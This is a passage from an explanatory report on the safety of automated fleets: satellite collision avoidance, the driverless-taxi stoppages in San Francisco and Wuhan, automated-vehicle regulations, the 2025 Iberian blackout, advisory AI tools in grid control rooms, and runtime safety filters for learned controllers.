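SpaceX publishes its trajectories every hour and wants other operators to do the same. It says in a filing that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither trajectories nor contact details. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) notes that some operators in the United States, Europe and Japan also withhold information. *In space traffic coordination, the biggest challenge may be coordination* (ISS Tracker) reports that the UN's space office has had to help operators avoid potential collisions at least twice, once because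 a Chinese operator had not answered repeated messages.

Shared data also has to be accurate. SpaceX has received some trajectories that were physically implausible and others with unrealistically small uncertainties. The second fault is harder to notice and can be more dangerous, because understated uncertainty can make a risky approach look safe. Assessors should compare published trajectories with the satellites' actual paths.

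### Separate orbits and workload forecasts

Lewis's preferred solution is to give each large fleet its own range of altitudes, or orbital shell, so that their working orbits do not cross. This would remove many encounters without relying on any rule about who moves. But satellites would still pass through other shells going up and down, and debris would cross all of them. Assigning shells would also favour whichever company arrived first. China's Thousand Sails fleet is expected to use some of the same regions as Starlink.

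Sgobba wants companies to forecast their avoidance manoeuvres before regulators license a fleet, and to show that the satellites have enough fuel and automation to carry out those manoeuvres. He points out that doubling the number of satellites in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

SpaceX has applied to expand Starlink to 100,000 satellites. At about 40 manoeuvres per satellite each year, that fleet would make 4 million. If each manoeuvre left a collision risk of 3 in 10 million, the expected number of collisions would be 1.2 a year. Keeping that number at today's 0.11 would require a risk of less than 3 in 100 million per manoeuvre. Lowering the risk threshold that triggers a manoeuvre could achieve that, but the satellites would then manoeuvre more often unless tracking also improved. A regulator should therefore ask for the expected risk across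 the whole fleet and the tracking accuracy that the forecast assumes.

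## Driverless taxi fleets: preparing for many vehicles to stop at once

Unlike a satellite, a driverless taxi can stop and wait, which is usually the safest choice when one car is in difficulty. But if one cause stops hundreds of cars on the same streets, they block traffic, including ambulances, and there may be too few staff to get them moving. Fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan failed this way within four months of each other.

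### What the car decides and what it asks

The car steers, brakes, chooses its lane and reacts to other road users without human help. Learned models handle much of this, and written rules check some of their outputs. The car can't wait for a person because it may have only a second or two to react, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road.

When the car has time to wait, it can request remote assistance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) defines this as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote person who has no direct control of the vehicle. That person might confirm that a traffic light is out of order, or that the car may go around a parked lorry. The car may reject the advice, a possibility that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks has had too little attention (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*).

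If the car cannot continue, it enters its fallback state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. It may park, or it may stop in the middle of a traffic lane. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. Engineers class a system as Level 4 if it can reach its fallback state without human help, and as Level 3 if a person must be ready to take over. In Smith's view, a car is arguably only Level 3 if it waits for a remote assistant in a live lane where a human driver would not stop. An assessor should therefore find out where the car waits for an answer and how long it waits before it parks.

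### What a crash record can show

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs one of the largest fleets. In 2025 its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

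These differences are large, and better methods probably wouldn't eliminate them. But the company's own staff did the analysis, and the human figures rest on police reports. Those reports miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate the number missed. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and the new UN and Chinese rules set a standard closer to that.

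Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to give a good estimate of a fleet's death rate. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet with that death rate would have a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. By the 3/n rule from the section on trains, a fleet needs about 250 million miles without a death to support the claim that its rate is no higher than the average, and about 500 million to support the claim that its rate is no higher than half the average. One death would raise the first figure to about 395 million.

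Large fleets are getting close to these distances. Waymo cited more than 100 million miles in December 2025. Baidu, whose Apollo Go service is one of the largest in China, reported over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a human driver by mid-2026, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 250 million miles in about 13 months. As with trains, though, each software update in those months would weaken the evidence.

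A crash rate also leaves out much of what worries critics. Waymo recalled its entire fleet in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such errors can be dangerous without causing a crash. A crash rate also wouldn't include a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance because a taxi is in the way.

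### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. With so many lights out, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

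More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 city hearing. This figure is surprisingly high, because Fortune reported that only hundreds of the company's cars operated in San Francisco, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put its whole fleet at just over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas. The figure may count some cars more than once.

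At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and the city's first responders moved at least two themselves. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests, which had stopped the cars, also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

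Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed on Sunday afternoon. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

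This seems right but incomplete, because the software design also contributed. Requesting confirmation was a sensible precaution for each car, but it became a hazard because a blackout makes many cars send requests at the same time, and each one stayed stopped in the road until it received an answer.

### How a queue of waiting cars grows

At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had per car, so outsiders cannot calculate what happened to the real queue. Invented figures can still illustrate how such a queue behaves.

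Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road in a blackout, and each drives for 5 minutes on average before it needs an answer from staff. If no car had to wait, about 200 requests would arrive each minute. Twenty staff who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 40 requests a minute, a fifth of that number.

The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. Each car then gets one answer every 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 minutes. It drives for 5 of those minutes, so

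average wait = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time = 25 − 5 = 20 minutes.

At any moment about 800 cars are standing still and 200 are driving. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 800 |
| 40 staff instead of 20 | 7.5 minutes | 600 |
| Cars drive for 10 minutes before asking | 15 minutes | 600 |
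| 500 cars on the road instead of 1,000 | 7.5 minutes | 300 |
| Cars drive for 30 minutes before asking | About half a minute | About 20 |

Doubling the staff helps less than one might expect, because cars that get answers sooner also send their next question sooner. The company would need at least 91 people to remove the queue by staffing alone. That many would be hard to justify on an ordinary day, because if each car sends one question every two hours, even 20 people are busy only about a fifth of the time. A company that staffs for ordinary demand can therefore seem to have plenty of people and still have too few in a blackout.

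The queue also builds quickly. If requests come at random times, about 500 cars are standing still after 5 minutes and nearly 700 after 10. A manager who takes 15 minutes to decide whether to suspend the service will be too late to prevent most of the blockage. This supports Koopman's view and suggests that the company should decide in advance what will trigger a suspension.

A real stoppage would probably be worse than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that a car drives off as soon as it gets its answer, but in San Francisco some robotaxis were blocking others. It also assumes that the connection between the cars and the staff works. If it fails, the staff cannot answer any cars, no matter how many people are in the control room.

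### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

A failed connection may have stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Between 80 and 100 cars stopped on main roads, including the city's ring roads, and some drivers could not avoid hitting them from behind. The police reported no injuries.

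Passengers had very different experiences. One pressed the emergency button, got an answer within seconds and left the car. Another, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Lu says a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and after about half an hour a recorded message blamed a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because of the fast traffic. A third passenger called customer service more than 20 times before getting through, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report.

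Another article on the same site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. It says the loss triggered the cars' fallback, which was to stop on the spot. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Lu's story fits this explanation, because that car could still drive and pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system had responded.

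Baidu has not confirmed that a lost connection stopped the cars, and the police said only that they suspected a system failure. A city transport official promised in April that the authorities would publish their findings, but in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had corrected. The lost connection is a plausible explanation, but outsiders cannot check it. If it is correct, the cloud platform was a potential source of common-cause failure, because every car needed its permission to keep moving.

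The outage also affected Baidu's competitors. By late April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations were back in force by 23 July. Baidu's service resumed in Wuhan in early August, in three outlying districts with simpler roads. Users in one district could place orders but waited a long time for a car.

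Restarting in quieter areas limits the harm if the cars stop again, but showing that they can now cope with a lost connection would require a test with the connection switched off. In August, Baidu also added network faults and communication failures to the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. This may affect Baidu's liability, but drivers stuck behind a stalled taxi haven't accepted those risks.

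### Preparing for the next outage

The most effective remedy is to reduce how often cars need help. Waymo has updated its fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively" and ask less often. In the invented example, this was the only single change that cleared nearly all the stopped cars from the road. But asking for confirmation also lets an assistant catch mistakes, so removing that step could let some through. Waymo can estimate how many by checking its records for how often an assistant's answer changed what the car was about to do. A rate of once in 10,000 requests would mean the check added little, while once in 50 would mean the cars still needed it.

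A car that loses its connection should also be able to pull over to the roadside by itself, as Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have done. To do this, it needs a stored map, working sensors and a rule for choosing where to stop, all on board. Eight hundred cars may not all find space along the kerb in a busy district, so the operator should know how many stopped cars its service area can hold.

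Companies still need staff for surges, because some questions will remain. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Shanghai's October 2026 measures for test and demonstration vehicles already require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). At one to three, a fleet of 1,000 would have 333 people on duty, far more than the 91 in the example. This is expensive, and few companies would keep such a ratio voluntarily once their cars rarely needed help. It might be cheaper to use trained staff who normally do other work, provided they can start within the few minutes in which the queue forms.

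Some cars will need a person on the spot. Shanghai's measures give operators 15 minutes to send someone to an immobilised car. If a company had ten recovery crews and each took half an hour per car, they could clear the 63 cars in San Francisco in a little over three hours, but 800 cars would take 40 hours. Physical recovery therefore works only if nearly all the fleet can move by itself.

The order in which staff help the cars also matters. If five taxis are stuck in a row, helping the fourth one first achieves nothing, and it may need help again once the road clears. Smith suggests that some companies may handle requests badly because they treat each car as independent, even though one car may be unable to leave until another moves. Waymo told the hearing that it had set up a triage system. A good triage system would prioritise cars that block an ambulance route, then cars that block other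 cars, and finally those parked at the kerb.

Cities can help by drawing an emergency geofence, a digital boundary that tells the cars to leave an area or stay out of it. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to comply with these boundaries, which are part of a California law on how autonomous vehicles deal with first responders. Geofences are useful around a fire or a crash, but they may not reach the cars during a communications failure, so a car that has lost its connection must already have a safe default behavior.

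Finally, the operator can take cars off the road before trouble starts. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Some cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This looks like an improvement on the blackout, although Waymo had a forecast to act on, which it would not have for a substation fire. Over the Fourth of July weekend, cars had blocked traffic in the city because they ran out of charge, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Cars stuck in the same traffic can run low together, so operators also need to consider battery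 reserves across the whole fleet.

### What UN Regulation 185 and GB 44721-2026 require

Two new sets of rules will govern how manufacturers get automated vehicles approved. UN Regulation 185, still a draft, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. China's GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, takes effect on 1 July 2027.

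The UN regulation requires the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human, monitor its performance after release, and store data for investigators, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. It relies more on this management system, a safety case and in-service reports than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is reasonable for learned controllers, since no list of test manoeuvres could cover every situation they will meet, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on what the auditors think to ask.

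The Chinese standard has similar parts. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, inspectors review the company's safety management and safety file, and independent laboratories then test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on roads. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver.

Sun Hang, one of the drafters of China's standard, told the news agency Xinhua that a Level 4 vehicle's fallback must aim to stop it in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic (唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). Stopping on the spot on a ring road would not meet that aim. According to 凤凰网, the draft submitted for approval in June also required the vehicle to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own systems. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance too. An assessor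 should check that the June requirement survived in full, because it directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan.

The UN text is weaker here. It prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, but the working group behind it lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first version does not address (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, have proposed further work on both the UN regulation and its global counterpart. The last drafts are due by January 2029, by which time the fleets may be many times larger.

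Neither set of rules appears to require tests of a whole fleet. Both are for approving a type of vehicle, and the tests they describe put one vehicle through a range of situations. A car could pass all of them by stopping safely and asking for help, even if the company had only one assistant for every thousand cars. The audits could cover staffing, since safety management continues after the vehicle goes on sale, but an auditor would have to raise it. Local permits suit fleet requirements better, because their conditions can depend on the number of cars and the streets they use. Cummings and Koopman both want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

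Such a condition could require a drill. The operator would replay a blackout in simulation, with the real remote staff answering the requests, and separately cut the connection to a group of real cars on closed roads. The regulator would limit how many cars may be stopped in traffic lanes at once and how long they may block an ambulance route. The operator would repeat the drill whenever the fleet grew by, say, half, because a staffing level that worked for 1,000 cars can fail for 1,500.

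## Power grids: keeping automatic and learned control within physical limits

A power grid cannot simply stop when something goes wrong, as a driverless taxi can by parking, because stopping it leaves everyone it serves without electricity. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and controllers have to handle faults while the grid is running. The fastest controllers act without human intervention, and nearly all of them follow fixed rules that engineers wrote long before anyone considered machine learning for the job.

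### Five layers, from milliseconds to hours

| Layer | Acts within | Controller | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | About a tenth of a second | Fixed rules in each device | Choose the settings in advance |
| Primary frequency response | Seconds | Fixed rules in each generator or inverter | Choose the settings and keep power in reserve |
| Automatic generation control | Tens of seconds to minutes | A central feedback program | Watch it, and suspend it if necessary |
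| Dispatch | Minutes to a day | An optimiser | Check the plan and override it |
| Control room | Minutes to hours | People, with simulations and some AI advice | Decide |

A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one place. If the reading passes a set value, the relay opens a switch, or "trips", to protect a line or generator from damage.

Primary response deals with a mismatch between generation and demand. When generation falls short, the spinning machines slow down slightly and the frequency of the whole grid drops. Each participating generator follows a rule called droop, under which it adds more power the further the frequency falls. With a typical setting on a 50 Hz grid, a drop of 0.1 Hz makes a generator add 5% of its capacity. All the generators measure nearly the same frequency, so they share the work without exchanging messages.

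Droop stops the fall but leaves the frequency a little low. Automatic generation control then changes the output of selected power stations until the frequency and the flows between neighbouring areas return to their planned values. This happens over tens of seconds to minutes, according to *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026).

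The optimiser above it looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. Operators normally also require the plan to survive the loss of any single line or generator, a condition called N-1 security. Control-room staff decide which equipment may go out of service for maintenance, what to do about an overloaded line, and how to restart the grid after a blackout. In many countries they also switch some of the equipment that controls voltage.

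### Why the fast layers cannot wait for people

When a power station suddenly disconnects, the energy stored in the remaining spinning machines covers the shortage for a moment. The frequency first falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where *f₀* is the normal frequency, *ΔP* is the lost power and *S* is the size of the system. *H* is the stored inertia, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines' energy could supply the whole system.

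If a 25 GW, 50 Hz system with 3 seconds of inertia loses 2 GW, its frequency falls by 50 × 2 / (2 × 3 × 25), or about 0.67 Hz a second. Without any response, it would be down 0.5 Hz after 0.75 seconds, 1 Hz after 1.5 seconds and 2 Hz after 3 seconds. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) notes that a deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can already trigger protection relays. At 48 Hz, the Spanish and Portuguese grids automatically disconnect customers, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. A person who needs 10 seconds to respond would be too late to prevent either.

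The formula gives only the initial rate, because primary response soon slows the fall. That response has to start within about a second, which is too soon for a person to approve it first.

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that do not automatically supply inertia. If *H* fell to 1.5 seconds, the example grid's frequency would fall by 1 hertz in the first 0.75 seconds. But inverters can change their output much faster than a steam turbine can, so a grid with little inertia can still be safe if its inverters are programmed to respond to the drop.

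### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grids on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind to result from overvoltage. The controllers involved were people who switched equipment by hand and fixed rules in relays and power plants, so AI was not the cause.

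Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in alternating-current equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, so something has to absorb the excess. Long lines produce reactive power when they carry little load and absorb it when they carry a lot.

The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Later the grid also began to oscillate, and the operators damped the oscillations using a procedure agreed between France and Spain. This reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. During the oscillations the voltage had sometimes been low, so staff had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to connect the rest manually and could not do so in time.

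| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada after a transformer trips |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
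| 12:33:29 | Spain and Portugal are without power |

The last of these times comes from the trade site Digital Substation, which reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

The voltage went out of control before the frequency did, so this event differs from the frequency example even though the three large losses add up to 2,010 MW. Until 12:33:19 the peninsula was still running in step with the rest of continental Europe, whose much larger inertia held the frequency up.

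### How protection made the overvoltage worse

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. Suppose a plant generates 500 MW and absorbs 100 Mvar of reactive power. If its output drops to 300 MW, it absorbs only 60 Mvar and the voltage rises. If it disconnects, the grid loses all 100 Mvar of absorption. A plant in voltage control mode, by contrast, absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises.

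Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage up and made the next one more likely. Disconnecting a plant at high voltage protects its equipment, and this is a sensible rule for a single plant. But when many plants disconnect in response to the same high voltage, they remove the reactive power absorption that all of them need. Testing each relay separately would not have revealed this cascade.

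The investigators found several faults that left little room for error:

- Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. That was very close to the level at which plants disconnect. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kV at one of the trips, although the trip itself may have affected the measurement.
- Some plants disconnected too early. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements, and some relays measured the voltage at a different place from the plant's connection to the grid.
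- Conventional power stations were supposed to help hold the voltage, but some did not follow their targets. The rules required them to do so only 75% of the time, set no requirement for how fast they should respond, and attached no financial penalty.
- Many rooftop and other small solar units also disconnected. The companies that run the local networks could not see their output in real time.

As a last automatic defence, the grids disconnected customers when the frequency fell. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it does not absorb reactive power, and it can raise the voltage further by taking load off the lines. ENTSO-E concluded that the defence plans could not stop the blackout because it was an overvoltage event.

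Digital Substation reports that the operators had calculated that morning that the grid was N-1 secure. This was probably true in the sense that the grid could survive one failure, but the relays responded to a shared voltage, so the first failure caused the second and third. An assessor should ask whether the security calculation includes the plants' protection settings and whether anyone has checked those settings on site.

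The official incident scale was also poorly suited to such a fast failure. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced by the blog gruizlegal (2026). The earlier oscillations did not count as violations either. An operator who searches such records for near misses could overlook a short overvoltage that nearly started a cascade.

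People had about two hours to deal with the unusual voltages, but only 19 seconds between the first large loss and the second. If staff had acted faster, they might have connected more reactors beforehand, but nobody could have helped after 12:33:16. The experts therefore recommend better automatic control, with plants that respond to the voltage itself, along with wider margins and corrected relay settings. ENTSO-E says the necessary technology already exists.

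Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, reasonably called the blackout a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews (2026)), but several of those factors had been present for years. For example, the Spanish rule that allowed 435 kV dates from 1998.

### AI in the control room

Utilities use AI mainly to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). A bad forecast can leave too little power in reserve, but operators and the automatic layers still have a chance to correct it. Since 2025, control-room staff have also begun using language models to find and interpret information.

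The California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, uses one of these assistants to review requests to take power lines and generators out of service. In 2025 the assistant was a pilot, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its suggestions would remain advisory. By 2026 it was in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which supplies the software.

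The operator's reliability service receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take about 40 hours of staff time. Every night, the software analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It compares them with past requests, checks their likely effects and flags anything unusual. Other agents answer questions about procedures with citations and monitor critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers make the final decision.

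Khuhro's figures cover speed but not how often the software misses a dangerous combination of outages. When asked about missed events, the panel of practitioners Khuhro describes recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. Human review may become less effective as reviewers get used to reading a finished report. The operator could measure this by inserting requests with known faults and counting how many get past both the software and the reviewer.

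Most of the other systems are at an earlier stage:

- EPRI (2026), a research institute that utilities fund, offers a tool called aLLarMa for testing. Operators can ask it about alarms in plain English and get help ranking them.
- The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, which also interprets alarms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists the obstacles, including a lack of training data because utilities keep theirs confidential, and extreme situations that the AI has never encountered in training.
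- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is designing agents that call conventional power-flow software to check an action before recommending it. Its researchers warn that language models invent types of data that do not exist, and that old data can lead to wrong answers, according to Khuhro.
- The Texas grid operator describes machine learning as support for its operators' decisions in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). MISO, which covers much of the central United States, has announced a partnership with Microsoft to use AI in its markets and planning (RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026)).

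*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also paying for tools to support operators in real time.

In Europe, the GridOptions tool described earlier likewise leaves the choice to the operator. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱汉斌, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan proposed in China by a team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology. Language-model agents would first help with single tasks such as forecasting and fault analysis, then work across several control desks, and finally carry out all of dispatch under human supervision. Their commands would have to stay within a set of safe actions and pass conventional checks such as N-1. The plan is a research framework, and the article does not report that any grid has adopted it.

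None of these assistants controls the grid in a closed loop, but they affect what operators see and how they rank it, so their mistakes can still matter. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI had used, what action it had taken and why. Incidents are hard to investigate without this information. Recording the data, model version and advice for each decision is a modest requirement, and an assessor should insist on it even for a purely advisory tool.

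Learned controllers that act by themselves are mostly a research subject. One that PNNL has worked on, HADREC, uses deep reinforcement learning for real-time emergency control. Such a controller might decide within a second how much demand to disconnect after a fault. Fixed rules already do this, but they apply the same steps whatever the fault, and a learned controller might disconnect fewer customers. It is hard to show that a learned controller will not make a disastrous choice in a fault it has never encountered.

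### How a runtime filter works

One way to keep a learned controller within physical limits is to put a safety layer beneath it, as railways do beneath the timetable. In grids, this layer is a runtime filter that researchers often build from a control barrier function. The filter has three parts.

1. **A safe set.** Engineers choose a function *h(x)* of the grid's state *x* that is positive when the grid is safe and zero at the limit. The filter's task is to keep *h(x)* ≥ 0.
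2. **A limit on how fast the margin may shrink.** The condition is dh/dt ≥ −a × h, where *a* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.
3. **The smallest correction.** If the controller's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter changes it just enough to meet the condition.

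If the condition always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−at), which never reaches zero.

The 25 GW grid can serve as an example, with frequency as its only variable and a lower limit of 49.5 Hz. Here *h* is the frequency minus 49.5, and *a* is 1 per second. The grid has just lost 2 GW, and its frequency is falling at 0.67 Hz per second. Each extra gigawatt, for instance from batteries, slows the fall by a third of a hertz per second. The filter therefore requires at least 3 × (0.67 − *h*) GW of extra power, or none if this is negative.

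| Frequency | Margin *h* | Fastest fall allowed | Extra power required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.00 Hz | 0.50 Hz | 0.50 Hz/s | 0.50 GW |
| 49.90 Hz | 0.40 Hz | 0.40 Hz/s | 0.80 GW |
| 49.75 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 0.25 Hz/s | 1.25 GW |
| 49.60 Hz | 0.10 Hz | 0.10 Hz/s | 1.70 GW |
| 49.50 Hz | 0 | 0 | 2.00 GW |

At 49.75 Hz, the filter raises a learned controller's order of 1 GW to 1.25 GW but leaves an order of 1.5 GW unchanged. If the filter adds only the minimum each time, the frequency is about 49.68 Hz after one second and 49.52 Hz after three, and it never crosses the limit. The required correction falls to zero as other generators make up the shortage.

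If *a* were 2, the filter would not intervene until the margin had shrunk to 0.33 Hz, and would then have to add power more steeply. This would give the controller more freedom but require faster equipment.

A real grid has many inverters, and a correction at one changes the frequency at the others. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese first define an ideal filter that calculates all the corrections together, but this is impractical because it needs data from the whole network at every moment. They then derive a version in which each inverter uses only its own measurements of the frequency and how fast it is changing, and they calculate how far the result can differ from the ideal.

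They tested the local version in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus network (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect). When demand suddenly rose by 525 MW at three places, the frequency at several inverters fell by more than the 0.07 Hz limit they had set without the filters. With the filters, it stayed within the limit, both with five inverters and five generators and with seven inverters and three generators. The filters supplemented ordinary droop control, not a learned controller, and nobody has yet shown the same result on a live grid.

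### What fails when the grid model is wrong

The filter's guarantee applies to the grid described by its equations, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the filter in the example works from an estimate that the grid has lost 1.6 GW, when it has really lost 2 GW. At 49.5 Hz, the limit it is supposed to guarantee, the filter adds only 1.6 GW, so the frequency keeps falling. The frequency settles at about 49.37 Hz, 0.13 Hz below the limit, where the filter's extra correction makes up the missing 0.4 GW. Measuring how fast the frequency changes avoids part of this problem, because the measurement reflects the real shortage.

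The equipment may also be unable to deliver the power the filter calls for. If the batteries in the example can supply only 1.5 GW, they reach full power when the frequency is still 0.17 Hz from the limit, and the frequency crosses the limit a second later. In Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's simulation, two inverters likewise reached their power limits, and the frequency at one of them fell too far. A filter therefore needs a guaranteed reserve of power, which costs money to keep idle. An assessor should check that market rules do not allow the owner to sell that reserve.

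Delay is also a problem. In the study's simulations, the filters prevented every violation only if their time constant, a measure of how slowly they react, was no more than about 0.012 seconds. Above that, violations appeared earlier and grew faster in the detailed model than in the simple model used for the design. This suggests that a proof based on the simple model will tend to overstate safety. The study left delays in measurement and power delivery to future work.

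Engineers also cannot make the filter as fast as possible, because calculating a rate of change from a noisy measurement amplifies the noise. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) explains that they therefore have to design the frequency sensor, the rate estimate and the filter together. It also lists grids with grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves, as an open problem. Such grids are likely to become more common as conventional power stations close.

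The most serious modeling error is to leave out the variable that exceeds its limits. Albustami and colleagues point out that many filters use simplified models that omit voltage. In Spain, such a filter would probably not have acted before the frequency fell at 12:33:19, and by then overvoltage had already disconnected more than 2,000 MW.

One method combines a filter for both voltage and frequency with a separate check made in advance. The check calculates an outer boundary around every state the grid could reach under a given range of disturbances, and confirms that all of those states are safe. This covers far more than the handful of simulated faults that engineers normally examine. The method was applied to two standard test networks. However, it assumes that equipment behaves smoothly between switching events, while the Iberian cascade consisted of one switching event after another.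 Anyone who relies on such a proof should therefore also show that no relay will trip within the region it covers.

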